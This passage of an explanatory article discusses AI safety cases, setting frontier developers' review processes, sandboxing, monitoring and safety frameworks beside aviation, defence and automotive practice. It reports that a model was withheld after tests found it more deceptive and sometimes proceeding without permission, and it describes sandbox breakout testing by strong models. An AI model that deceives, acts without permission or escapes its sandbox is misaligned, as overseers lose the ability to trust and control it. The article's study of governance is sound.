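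The last of these resembles what the CAA called backing evidence, since it gives investigators a reason to trust the records. Most of the others are methods, which don't make a safety case on their own, because a developer could follow all of them and still have to explain why the remaining chance of escape is acceptable. Companies using ISO 26262 had the same problem when they compiled every required report but left out the argument.

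Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. The same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI acted on unfavourable evidence before release, which is the purpose of searching for counter-evidence, but nothing indicates that a written safety case prompted the decision.

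By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of the model's behaviour, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This brings its practice closer to the through-life approach that Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. As with UL 4600, outsiders can't judge the argument for a particular model from a description of the process.

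Other developers have made similar commitments under different names. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a requirement in Anthropic's policy for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", so the 2025 wording may not reflect its current requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the early policies it compared, from three developers, included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient.

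Legal duties have grown alongside these voluntary policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It also describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of the models that these rules cover. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, this is a safety framework, which applies to a whole organisation, while a safety case argues that a particular system is safe. Buhl and colleagues suggested that regulators could use safety cases to check whether a developer had met a general legal duty to manage risk. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still thought that frontier AI lacked the established regulations and standards from which engineers in other industries derive their safety requirements.

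OpenAI has called for international standards that would provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could give reviewers the common scale that defence contractors lacked after 2004. It would also let the companies that write safety cases help decide how much evidence is enough, a decision the CAA and the Ministry of Defence kept for themselves.
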